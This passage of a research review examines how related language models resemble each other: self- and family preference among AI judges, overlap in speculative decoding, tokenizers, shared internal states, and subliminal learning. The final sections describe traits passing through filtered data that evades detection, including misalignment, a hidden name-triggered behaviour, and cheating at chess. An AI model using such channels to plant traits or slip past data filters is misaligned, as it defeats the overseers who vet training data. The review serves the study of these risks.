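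The two published averages do permit an estimate, however. Let $s$ be the number of places by which the writer ranks its answer above the six unrelated judges' average, and let $t$ be the same figure for the writer's sibling. The sibling is one of the seven "other" judges in the first comparison, which gives

$$s - \frac{t}{7} = 1.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s+t}{2} = 1.27$$

Solving these gives $t \approx 1.16$ and $s \approx 1.39$. If both averages weight the models equally, an answer gets more than 80% as much extra support from a sibling of its writer as from the writer itself. Most self-preference in this experiment would then be family preference. Families may still differ widely, and the two OpenAI models, which favoured themselves most, could account for much of the average.

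Some of the differences between judges come from the limits of the scale. Claude Opus 5 favoured itself by only 0.97 positions, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked them first almost every time, so it could hardly have shown a larger preference. A judge whose answers usually come fourth can move them up by three places.

Doctors have not yet finished checking the rankings, so some of the preference may be justified. A judge may correctly see merits in its family's answers that judges from other families undervalue.

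The same study had judges rank the answers to 200 of the questions twice, once without names and once with the true names attached. Self-preference was slightly lower with names (1.15 positions) than without them (1.24), so hiding authorship did not reduce the bias.

That result counts against simple self-recognition. If judges favour an answer because they believe they wrote it, removing doubt about authorship should increase the preference. But developers may have trained their models to avoid obvious favouritism, so a visible name could strengthen both the preference and the tendency to suppress it, and the two effects would partly cancel. Attaching *false* names would be more informative, because it would change what a judge believes about authorship without changing the answer.

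The opposite test would be to paraphrase the answers, changing the wording but keeping the content. None of these judge studies tried it. An unrelated model could do the rewriting, as suggested earlier for reasoning traces, provided human readers checked that the answers' quality hadn't changed. If family preference remained, it would have to come from content or structure. If it disappeared, wording would be responsible, but the result wouldn't separate familiarity from recognition, because paraphrasing would make a relative's text both less predictable and harder to recognise.

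On present evidence, familiarity or shared taste explains family preference better than recognition does. A writer's siblings show most of the preference for its text that the writer itself shows, although they did not write it, and revealing true names does not increase the preference. Recognition may still add to a judge's preference for its *own* text, especially in the programming results. It can explain preference for a sibling's text only if judges often mistake that text for their own.

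### When the preference disappears or reverses

Pombal and colleagues also found judges that seem to treat their relatives more harshly. On HealthBench, the family ratio was 0.78 and 0.72 for the two Llama 4 judges and about 0.9 for the two Claude judges. Since this ratio reflects both the judges' bias and the quality of the writers, a family whose errors are easy to spot could get a low ratio even if its judges aren't biased against it.

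Their published grid of HealthBench scores allows a better comparison. It shows how far each judge overrated or underrated each model, after removing the judge's general leniency. For every model, one can subtract the unrelated judges' average from the sibling judges' average, leaving out the model's judgement of itself. Averaging within families gives these lifts, on a 100-point scale:

| Family | Extra credit from sibling judges |
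|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3.4 points |
| OpenAI | 1.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3 | −0.2 points |
| Llama 4 | −1.6 points |

The Claude reversal disappears, but the Llama one remains. The average over the five families is only 0.7 points, and even the two clear positive results are doubtful. Most of Gemma's lift comes from its smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, and without that judge the lift falls to about half a point. OpenAI's lift comes mainly from GPT-5's answers, which weak judges badly underrated. GPT-oss-120B underrated them less, perhaps because it is a better judge rather than because it is a relative.

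*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no family preference in a study of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The answers came from a Llama model, a Qwen3 model and Sarvam-M, which was built for Indian languages. Forty judges scored each answer separately. For each family, the researchers took the scores its judges gave their relative's answers and subtracted both the human scores and the scores from unrelated judges.

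The remaining family advantage was +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam-M, −0.035 for Qwen3 and −0.008 for Llama. To see what chance would produce, they assigned judges to families at random 20,000 times. Random assignments often gave results at least as large as the real ones (p = 0.58, 0.71 and 0.95).

A high p-value doesn't show that the effect is zero. If the tests were two-sided and the random results roughly normal, these p-values imply that chance would typically move the three estimates by about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations. The 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues found converts very roughly to 0.2 standard deviations here. The test would probably have detected an effect of that size for Sarvam-M, but could easily have missed it for Qwen3 and Llama.

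The Sarvam-M result is harder to dismiss, although most of its judges were versions of the model that Mukherjee and colleagues had trained on human ratings or shown rated examples. Either step could have weakened a preference that the original model had.

The scores in this study were also poor measures of quality. Judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's scores and 0.18 with one another's. The typical untrained judge used less than half the range that people used. With so little signal in the scores, a consistent preference for relatives' answers may be as hard to detect as a consistent preference for good ones. The one pair of Qwen3 judges had a similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for the average pair. Relatives can therefore judge alike without favouring their family's answers.

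Differences in how judges gave their verdicts probably explain part of the disagreement between studies. Awuni et al. and Ansari et al. had judges compare answers side by side and found clear preferences. The judges in HealthBench and in the study of Indian-language health advice scored one answer at a time. Pombal et al. tried both methods with the same open-weight judges on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, and found much stronger self-preference in side-by-side comparisons. A small preference can decide which of two similar answers a judge picks, yet be too small to change the score the judge gives either one.

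In the medical rankings, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less on a five-point scale than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. It apparently gives low scores in general and even lower ones to its competitors, so a study that used only its raw scores would find a bias against its own answers.

However, side-by-side comparison doesn't always produce a large preference. Stahl and colleagues describe their judges' family biases as minor. Those judges were large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, from three of the four families in *Who Judges Matters*, so the difference in results must come mostly from the texts or the analysis.

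The texts were less evenly matched. Feedback from the untrained Qwen model ranked about twelfth among the 14 systems. If a preference raises a family's support from 48% to 55%, the same shift in log-odds would raise a writer's win rate from 10% to only about 13%. Half of the feedback from the three families also came from models that the researchers had trained to write specific, actionable comments. That training may have replaced some of each family's usual wording with a common style, so a related judge would find less of it familiar.

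## What related models share: word choices, tokenizers and internal states

A judge can find a relative's text familiar only if related models tend to choose the same words. They do, but in one-word answers the extra similarity between relatives is small compared with the similarity among all language models. In long solutions, related models can differ less in their next-word predictions than unrelated models do, especially for words like "wait" and "however".

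### Unusual answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", to 105 models, eight times each. Most of the agreement had nothing to do with family. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 categories one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Models that avoided the most common answer usually agreed on a second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

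Parikh looked for family resemblance by comparing models only on answers other than the most common one, giving rarer answers more weight. Of the 105 models, 93 had at least one relative on the panel. For 56 of those 93, the model with the most similar answers was a relative.

The baseline for comparison is 43, with a standard deviation of 2.2. It comes from a simulation that replaced each answer with a random one that was about as common. For example, a model that had named a rare cheese now named another rare cheese. In the simulation, a model's neighbour was a relative almost half the time, much more often than by pure chance. The largest family, GPT, had 16 members, so a randomly chosen neighbour would be a relative at most one time in seven.

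Much of that increase comes from general habits, such as how far a model strays from the popular answers, and related models may share these habits. When four Claude models did not choose the most common answer, they chose the second or third most common 65% to 82% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 18% of the time. The difference between 56 and 43 therefore probably understates how much related models resemble each other.

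None of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out once Parikh controlled for these habits. Parikh attributes this to low statistical power, because two models share few rare answers in 96 categories. The pooled results also suggest that the effect on any one pair is small. On Parikh's similarity score, relatives were 6.01 points more alike than unrelated models, compared with 2.66 in the simulation. Two models gain about 6.6 points on this score if they always share an answer that 1% of the field gives. The extra 3.35 points are what two relatives would gain by sharing one such answer about half the time, in one of the 96 categories.

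Later training can also change which words related models use. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 share the same pretraining, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

One-word answers probably understate how much family matters in a reasoning trace. A trace can contain thousands of tokens, so a slight preference for certain phrases can show up many times.

### How well one model predicts another

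Two models may both answer "oak" and still disagree about how likely the other trees are. The *overlap* between their predictions measures this. For each possible next token $x$, take the smaller of the two probabilities, then add them up:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$$

Suppose three tokens could come next. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the smaller probability for each token gives an overlap of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.9. Model C gives the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its overlap with model A is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.6. Identical predictions have an overlap of 1.

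Overlap can be high even when two models have different top choices. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another reverses them, the overlap is 0.98, but a test that compared only their top choices would show no agreement.

Developers already measure overlap for *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model (the drafter) proposes the next few tokens and a large model (the target) checks them all at once. The target accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, where $p$ is the target's probability and $q$ the drafter's. At the first rejection, the target supplies its own token and the drafter starts again from there. The final text has the same distribution as if the target had written it alone.

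*The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) shows why the acceptance rate equals the overlap. The drafter proposes token $x$ with probability $q(x)$, so the chance that it proposes $x$ and the target accepts it is $q(x) \times \min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which is the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. If model B drafts for model A in the example, model B proposes the third token 20% of the time, and model A accepts it half the time because model A assigns it half the probability. Model A always accepts the other two tokens, so the acceptance rate is 90%.

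(This applies when the target samples its tokens at random. If the target always picks its most likely token, it accepts only that token, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out.)

The predictions of unrelated models can still overlap substantially, because grammar and common phrases make many tokens predictable. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), the original paper on the method, reports that even a simple table of which word tends to follow which had an acceptance rate of 0.2 on English-to-German translation. Language models about a hundred times smaller than their targets typically reached 0.5 to 0.9.

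In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) compared two drafters for a target model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. One drafter was the target's 1.5B sibling from DeepSeek, which Meng calls "same-family", and the other was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Meng calls "cross-family". Each drafter proposed five tokens at a time.

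| | DeepSeek drafter | Alibaba drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens accepted out of five | 3.94 | 2.67 |
| Overlap on words like "wait", "however" and "check" | 0.788 | 0.444 |

The difference in accepted tokens exaggerates how much the two drafters differ, because one rejection also discards all the tokens after it. If the overlap were the same at every token, these counts would correspond to overlaps of about 0.92 and 0.80.

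The "cross-family" label is also misleading, because all three models descend from Qwen2.5. The main difference is that only the target and the DeepSeek drafter had DeepSeek's fine-tuning, though their starting models also had extra mathematical training. The result is good evidence that shared post-training can make two models' predictions more alike than shared ancestry alone does. It doesn't show how well a Llama or Gemma drafter would do.

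The difference was large on words that signal a pause or a change of direction, but the target accepted numbers and mathematical operators at least 93% of the time from either drafter. Related models may therefore differ less in how they calculate than in when they stop to check, which fits the explanation that relatives share a reasoning style. The Alibaba drafter's overlap rose by 0.03 from the first half of the solutions to the second, compared with 0.01 for the DeepSeek drafter, so a model may partly adapt to unfamiliar text as it reads more of it.

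However, Meng tested only one target, so these results don't separate family from the drafter's general quality. The DeepSeek drafter may simply be better at predicting long mathematical reasoning, whichever model writes it. Adding Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a second target would make a crossed design. If family matters, the Alibaba drafter should trail the DeepSeek drafter by less, or even beat it, on that target.

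Speed can't replace acceptance rates in such a comparison, because a much smaller drafter can be faster overall even if the target rejects more of its proposals. In *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025), Gemma-2-9B summarised news articles at 37.5 tokens per second with an unrelated drafter and 26.0 with the related Gemma-2-2B. The unrelated drafter has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as the related one.

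Greater overlap doesn't necessarily make a message more useful. A receiver that could predict every word of a solution could have written it, so it would probably gain little from reading it. An unrelated producer's text may be less predictable because it contains a step the receiver would have missed.

### When a shared tokenizer matters

Sharing a tokenizer sounds as though it should help a receiver read its relative's messages. In ordinary use it gives no direct advantage, because of how text passes between models:

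1. The producer generates a sequence of numbers, each standing for one token in its vocabulary.
2. The producer's tokenizer turns the numbers into text.
3. The experimenter puts the text into the receiver's prompt.
4. The receiver's tokenizer cuts the text into its own tokens.

Step 2 removes the producer's token boundaries. An unrelated receiver then processes the text in the tokens it was trained on, so it doesn't need the producer's.

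One exception arises when an experimenter cuts off a message in the middle of a word, as can happen in studies that give receivers only the opening of a trace. Timor and colleagues use an example in which the drafter has separate tokens for "hello_" and "world", while the target also has a single token for "hello_world". If the message stops after "hello_", a model with only the shorter tokens can easily continue with "world", but a model that normally processes the whole string as one token has rarely had to continue from that point and may do it badly.

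In *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon*, Fonał (2026) shows how much damage such boundary errors can do. The target was Bielik 11B, a Polish model, and none of the three drafters shared its tokenizer. In two conditions, Fonał converted each drafter's tokens into text and then into the target's tokens, either alone or together with the five tokens before them. The preceding text matters because a tokenizer may use different tokens for the Polish word "w" ("in") and for the same letter at the start of "wino" ("wine"). In a third condition, Fonał passed the token numbers to the target without translating them. The table gives the range of acceptance rates across three sets of Polish text.

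| Drafter | Converted alone | Converted with preceding text | Numbers not translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–11% | 41–45% | 12–30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3–9% | 36–42% | 11–27% |
| Bielik 1.5B | 12–19% | 22–31% | 12–29% |

The models were the same in every condition, so the large differences within each row come from the conversion. In this experiment, a boundary problem could arise every two tokens, but a shortened reasoning trace has only one cut, so the effect on a usefulness score is probably far smaller. Experimenters can avoid the problem by cutting at the end of a sentence.

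Token numbers passed directly from one model to another are a clearer case, because the same number usually stands for different strings in different vocabularies. Relatives can often exchange these numbers safely. Meng found no conflicts among the 151,658 tokens that the Alibaba drafter shared with its target. Fonał's untranslated numbers did best on Wikipedia text, which Fonał attributes to long runs of identical tokens. A drafter can continue a repeated number without any idea what it stands for. (The number sequences in experiments on hidden signals are different, because they are ordinary digits written as text.)

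The third exception is a string, such as a long Polish word, that is a single token in one vocabulary and several tokens in another. The word may be easier to process for the receiver that has it as a single token. If this is true in every producer's messages, the effect counts toward the receiver's general ability to benefit. It adds to the family advantage only if related producers use such words more often than unrelated producers do.

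Fonał's results also show that a shared developer doesn't guarantee similar predictions. Bielik 1.5B shares the target's developer and specialisation in Polish, yet with the better conversion it had the lowest acceptance rate of the three drafters. Its weights came from Qwen2.5, while the target's architecture came from Mistral. Fonał attributes this low rate to the small model's Polish tokenizer, but elsewhere describes the model's vocabulary as overlapping more with the target's than the other two drafters' vocabularies do.

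The difference between Fonał's rates and Meng's doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar tokenizer, because the studies also differ in language and models, and Fonał had no drafter with the target's tokenizer. Fonał's method also accepts only exact matches. Timor and colleagues prove that exact matching generally accepts fewer tokens than the standard rule when the target samples at random. If model A from the earlier example drafted for an identical copy of itself, the two would independently choose the same token only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), even though their overlap is 1.

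Different tokenizers also make it misleading to compare probabilities per token. Suppose two models each give the string "hello_world" a probability of 0.2. One treats it as a single token, so its log-probability per token is ln 0.2, or −1.61. The other gives "hello_" a probability of 0.4 and "world" a probability of 0.5. Its total is also −1.61, but its average per token is −0.80, so the text looks more predictable to it. A fairer comparison uses the log-probability of the whole text, or divides that total by the number of characters. (Even then, a model may be able to build the same string from different tokens, and an exact calculation has to add up all the ways.)

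The standard rule for speculative decoding fails for the same reason. It divides the target model's probability for a token by the draft model's, and *OmniDraft* (2025) notes that this requires both models to assign a probability to the same token.

None of the studies discussed here isolates how much of a usefulness score comes from a shared tokenizer. An experimenter could test this by giving one receiver the same message twice, once with the receiver's usual token boundaries and once with the producer's boundaries wherever the receiver's vocabulary allows them. Only the tokenization would differ, so any change in accuracy would come from it.

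### Messages sent as internal states

Family matters much more when models exchange internal states instead of text. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model stores vectors computed from the text in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Another model could save time by using this cache, but the vectors depend on the weights that produced them. An identical copy can use the cache as it is, while a model with different weights may not be able to use it without some form of translation.

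Even closely related models may need a translation step before one can use the other's cache. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from one model's cache to another's, using 500 passages that both models had processed. They then measured how much of its normal accuracy the receiving model kept when it used the translated cache instead of reading the text itself. The last column below adjusts for correct guesses.

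| Family | Producer to receiver | Accuracy retained | Retained after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 3 | 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% |

The weakest results come from pairs within one family, so being related doesn't guarantee good translation. For the difficult Ministral pairs, a nonlinear map recovered up to 37 percentage points on one benchmark, which suggests that the linear map had failed to carry over information that was there. Heo and colleagues tested no unrelated pairs, so the results don't show how much easier translation is between relatives.

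A trained connection can also link unrelated models. In *LatComm*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model read a passage and compressed its internal states into a small packet of vectors. A second model then answered questions using the packet, without seeing the passage. The researchers trained only the connection.

As a baseline, they trained the same kind of connection but gave the receiver an identical packet for every question. The real packets improved accuracy by 3.5 to 5.6 points over this baseline in the six model pairs tested. Two Qwen3.5 producers, the 0.8B and the 9B, each sent packets to a Qwen receiver and a Gemma receiver, and the average improvement was 5.1 points for each receiver. The related receiver had no obvious advantage, but without a Gemma producer, these pairs can't separate the effect of family from the receiver's ability to benefit. Every new pair also needs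 its own trained connection.

Lin and colleagues also gave the receiver a packet from the wrong passage. Accuracy fell to 45.6%, well below the 60.3% baseline with the constant packet, so a message about something else can evidently mislead a receiver. The control suggested earlier, in which the receiver gets a solution to a different question, might therefore lower accuracy and make the real message look more useful than it is.

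In *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models communicate through a shared, numbered list of 221 English words, without exchanging vectors or training a connection. When the sending model reads "A is red and sweet", it sends the object's label and the numbers for "red" and "sweet". The receiving model looks up its own vectors for those words and adds them to its internal states. Its vector for "red", computed beforehand, is the average change in its internal state when "red" replaces "unknown" in a sentence, measured over twelve contexts.

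The researchers tested this on short descriptions of two objects. To succeed, a receiver had to correctly answer four questions about the original description and a version with one property swapped. Success rates ranged from 72.0% to 98.3% across 25 pairs of different models. When the researchers linked the words to the wrong vectors, success rates never exceeded 4.4%, so the receivers were using the meanings of the words.

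This experiment used the same three producers with every receiver, which makes it possible to estimate a family advantage. The table below compares the Qwen producer with the average of the Gemma and GPT-OSS producers. The unrelated receivers are Granite, OLMo and Mistral models.

| Producer | Four Qwen3.5 receivers | Three unrelated receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.7% | 85.6% |
| Average of Gemma and GPT-OSS | 89.0% | 85.7% |

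The Qwen producer led by 1.7 points with Qwen receivers and trailed by 0.1 with the others, for an estimated family advantage of 1.8 points. Without the OLMo-3 receiver, that estimate drops to −0.4. When the receivers got the same words as ordinary text, the estimate with all the receivers was −0.2 points. Producers that can only choose from 221 plain words can show little family style, so the lack of a clear advantage here is weak evidence about longer messages.

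The receivers' internal organisation still mattered. Adding the vectors at an early layer worked for every receiver, but adding them at middle layers worked well only for the two 27B Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B could still use facts added halfway through the network, while Qwen3.5-27B, the previous version at the same size, could not.

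## Training experiments on hidden signals

The best evidence for hidden signals comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's text instead of reading it in a prompt. The effect can be far larger than any family advantage in the reading experiments, and it is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same weights.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

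Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model in its system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) that it loved owls. The model then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy never received the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

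Nature published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Control students, which trained on output from a teacher with no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Training on numbers therefore doesn't create the preference by itself.

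The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. They kept only its traces that reached correct answers and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

The filters could have missed some reference to the trait. To check, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, showed a model examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

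The best evidence against a missed reference is that the data affected only certain students. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the exception, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a network's weights. In 2025 they wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The press release for the Nature version uses the more cautious word "mainly".

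### Why imitation carries the trait along

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small step $D$. Let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs, for whatever text the student trains on. The core of the argument has three steps:

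1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $JD$.
2. To reduce the squared difference, the student changes its weights along $J^\top J D$. (The transposed matrix $J^\top$ turns a difference in outputs back into a change in weights.)
3. The product of this change with the teacher's step is a squared length:

$$D \cdot (J^\top J D) = (JD) \cdot (JD) = \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so imitation can't push the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's step. Imitation moves the student toward the teacher whenever their outputs on the training text differ at all, even if that text has nothing to do with the trait.

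The student picks up the trait because of how the teacher acquired it. If a training step increased the teacher's preference for owls, it moved the teacher in the direction $D$, which raises that preference fastest. Any small update to the student whose dot product with $D$ is positive then raises the student's preference too.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and one output. Raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 3, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1, so $J = (3, -1)$. If the teacher's step is $D = (1, 2)$, its output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. To copy this rise, the student moves along $(3, -1)$. Its second weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but the dot product with $D$ is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the student still moves partly in the teacher's direction.

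Step 3 fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student then has its own matrix, $K$. Even if the student's initial outputs matched the teacher's outputs before the teacher's step, the student would move along $K^\top J D$, and the product with $D$ would be $(KD) \cdot (JD)$. $KD$ and $JD$ are different vectors, so this product can be negative. With $K = (1, -1)$, the student moves along $(1, -1)$ and the product is 1 − 2 = −1, so the student moves away from the teacher's trait while copying the teacher's output.

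In practice, the outputs of two unrelated models also differ for many reasons that have nothing to do with owls, and imitation acts on those differences too. The product is undefined if the networks have different numbers of weights.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, it covers only the first step from the shared weights. After that the student's matrix changes, and later steps are not guaranteed to keep helping.

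The owl teacher doesn't quite fit the theorem either, because an instruction gave it the trait, so its weights never changed and $D$ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way around this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal states, which a small change in weights could also produce. When they removed this vector from a teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they left the vector in place, the students developed one that pointed in nearly the same direction.

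Cloud and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learns to classify the digits. A student with the same starting weights then learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never sees a digit or a label in training, it classifies more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

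### Testing students from other families

Blank and colleagues tested two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-3-7B, using each as a teacher for the other. The table shows how often students named the cat as their favourite animal.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |
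| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

They repeated the two unrelated pairings with dogs and tigers. The largest rise in all six tests was 1.3 points.

These results cover three of the four teacher-student pairings in a crossed design, leaving out an OLMo student with an OLMo teacher. Even if that student had learned nothing from its teacher, the formula for the family advantage would give ((65.7 + 0) − (−0.8 + 0.2))/2, or about 33 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the advantages for reasoning traces, because the score here is how often a student names cats, not its accuracy on a task.

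Being from the same model family as the teacher didn't help students that didn't share its weights. Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 14B parameters on the 7B teacher's numbers, and the students' rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found some transfer between families. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but two runs with 200,000 of the sequences showed the same gap.

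The two studies don't really conflict. Blank and colleagues' standard method uses 10,000 sequences, so the Llama student saw about a hundred times as much data as their student models did. A weak signal could be detectable with that much data but not with 10,000 sequences.

The gap between the Qwen and Llama students may exaggerate the effect of family, though, because Llama could be bad at picking up such signals from any teacher. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues saw it for some animals when the teacher was also a Llama model. Adding a Llama teacher to the million-sequence experiment would show how much of the gap is due to family.

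Counting only the answers that name a single animal may also miss some transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 related answers. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". All the teachers and students came from the same checkpoint, so it is unknown whether unrelated students also drift toward neighbouring answers.

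### A skill that passes between copies

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on a task, which is closer to usefulness than a favourite animal is. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything with words related to counting letters or spelling.

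After training on these answers, a fresh copy of the original Qwen3.6 model scored 59.8% on letter counting, a gain of 32.5 points. In a first version of the experiment, with a different fine-tuning setup, the gain was 16.8 points. A control student in that version, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a Nemotron model from NVIDIA on answers from a Qwen3.6 teacher. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. But none of the successful transfers in the paper used a Nemotron teacher, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Llama.

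Other traits passed between copies. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained only on numbers it generated answered in French for 23.5% of such questions, and never when the question contained a man's name. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess attempted to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

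### Which kind of kinship matters

"The same model" means the same starting weights, architecture, and training text in the same order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these separately. They used several OLMo models and Pythia, a set of small open research models that includes versions differing only in their random initial weights or in the order of their pretraining text.

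As before, students trained on filtered numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. Tang and colleagues measured the probability that each student assigned to the animal's name and compared it with the probabilities from control students. The middle column below gives the share of students whose probability was higher than *every* control's. The last column gives the median increase among only those students.

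| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
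| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every condition had far more successful students than chance would produce, so Tang and colleagues are right that none of these shared properties is necessary. But a teacher of a different model usually passed on only a small fraction of what a copy did. The medians make the weak conditions look stronger than they were, because they leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models tended to come after very long training, which had started to damage the students' general language ability.

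Belonging to the same family seems to add little once the weights differ. Two Pythia models with different initial weights still share a developer, an architecture and the same pretraining text, though in a different order. Their median increase was no higher than the median increase between Pythia and OLMo. The comparison is rough because successful students make up a different share of each group, but it is consistent with the failed transfers between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

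Models also differ in how well they send and receive hidden signals. Tang and colleagues saved copies of Pythia at 13 points in pretraining and paired each copy as a teacher with each copy as a student. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close together the two copies were in training, explained 95% to 98% of the variation. The correction plays the same role as the pairing effect $g$. Because the two factors multiply, $F$ could be positive here without any family effect, as in the earlier example of receivers that differ in how strongly they respond to quality.

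### When the signal has an ordinary meaning

The advantage of same-model pairs nearly disappears in another experiment by Tang and colleagues. The student wrote ordinary text itself, then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Teachers passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the teacher built on a different model than from one built on its own base model.

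In this setting, though, the trait is hardly hidden. The text didn't mention bears, but bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they did for the untrained model. Any student that shares those tokens can learn from such a list that bear-related words are more likely, whatever its weights.

Tang and colleagues tested this by training on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and deleting animal names. Transfer between copies fell sharply but didn't vanish. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Apparently, most of the transfer between the two sizes came from the word "bear" itself, while some of the transfer between copies came from something else.

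*Phantom transfer*, a variant that uses ordinary prose, shows a similar pattern. For example, a teacher model that favors Catholicism answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to Catholicism. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining text does change students from other families. They found that about one in two hundred of the filtered answers contained words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, like "grace" and "reverence". When they generated new text and filtered it with a different judge model, students named Catholicism only about half as often.

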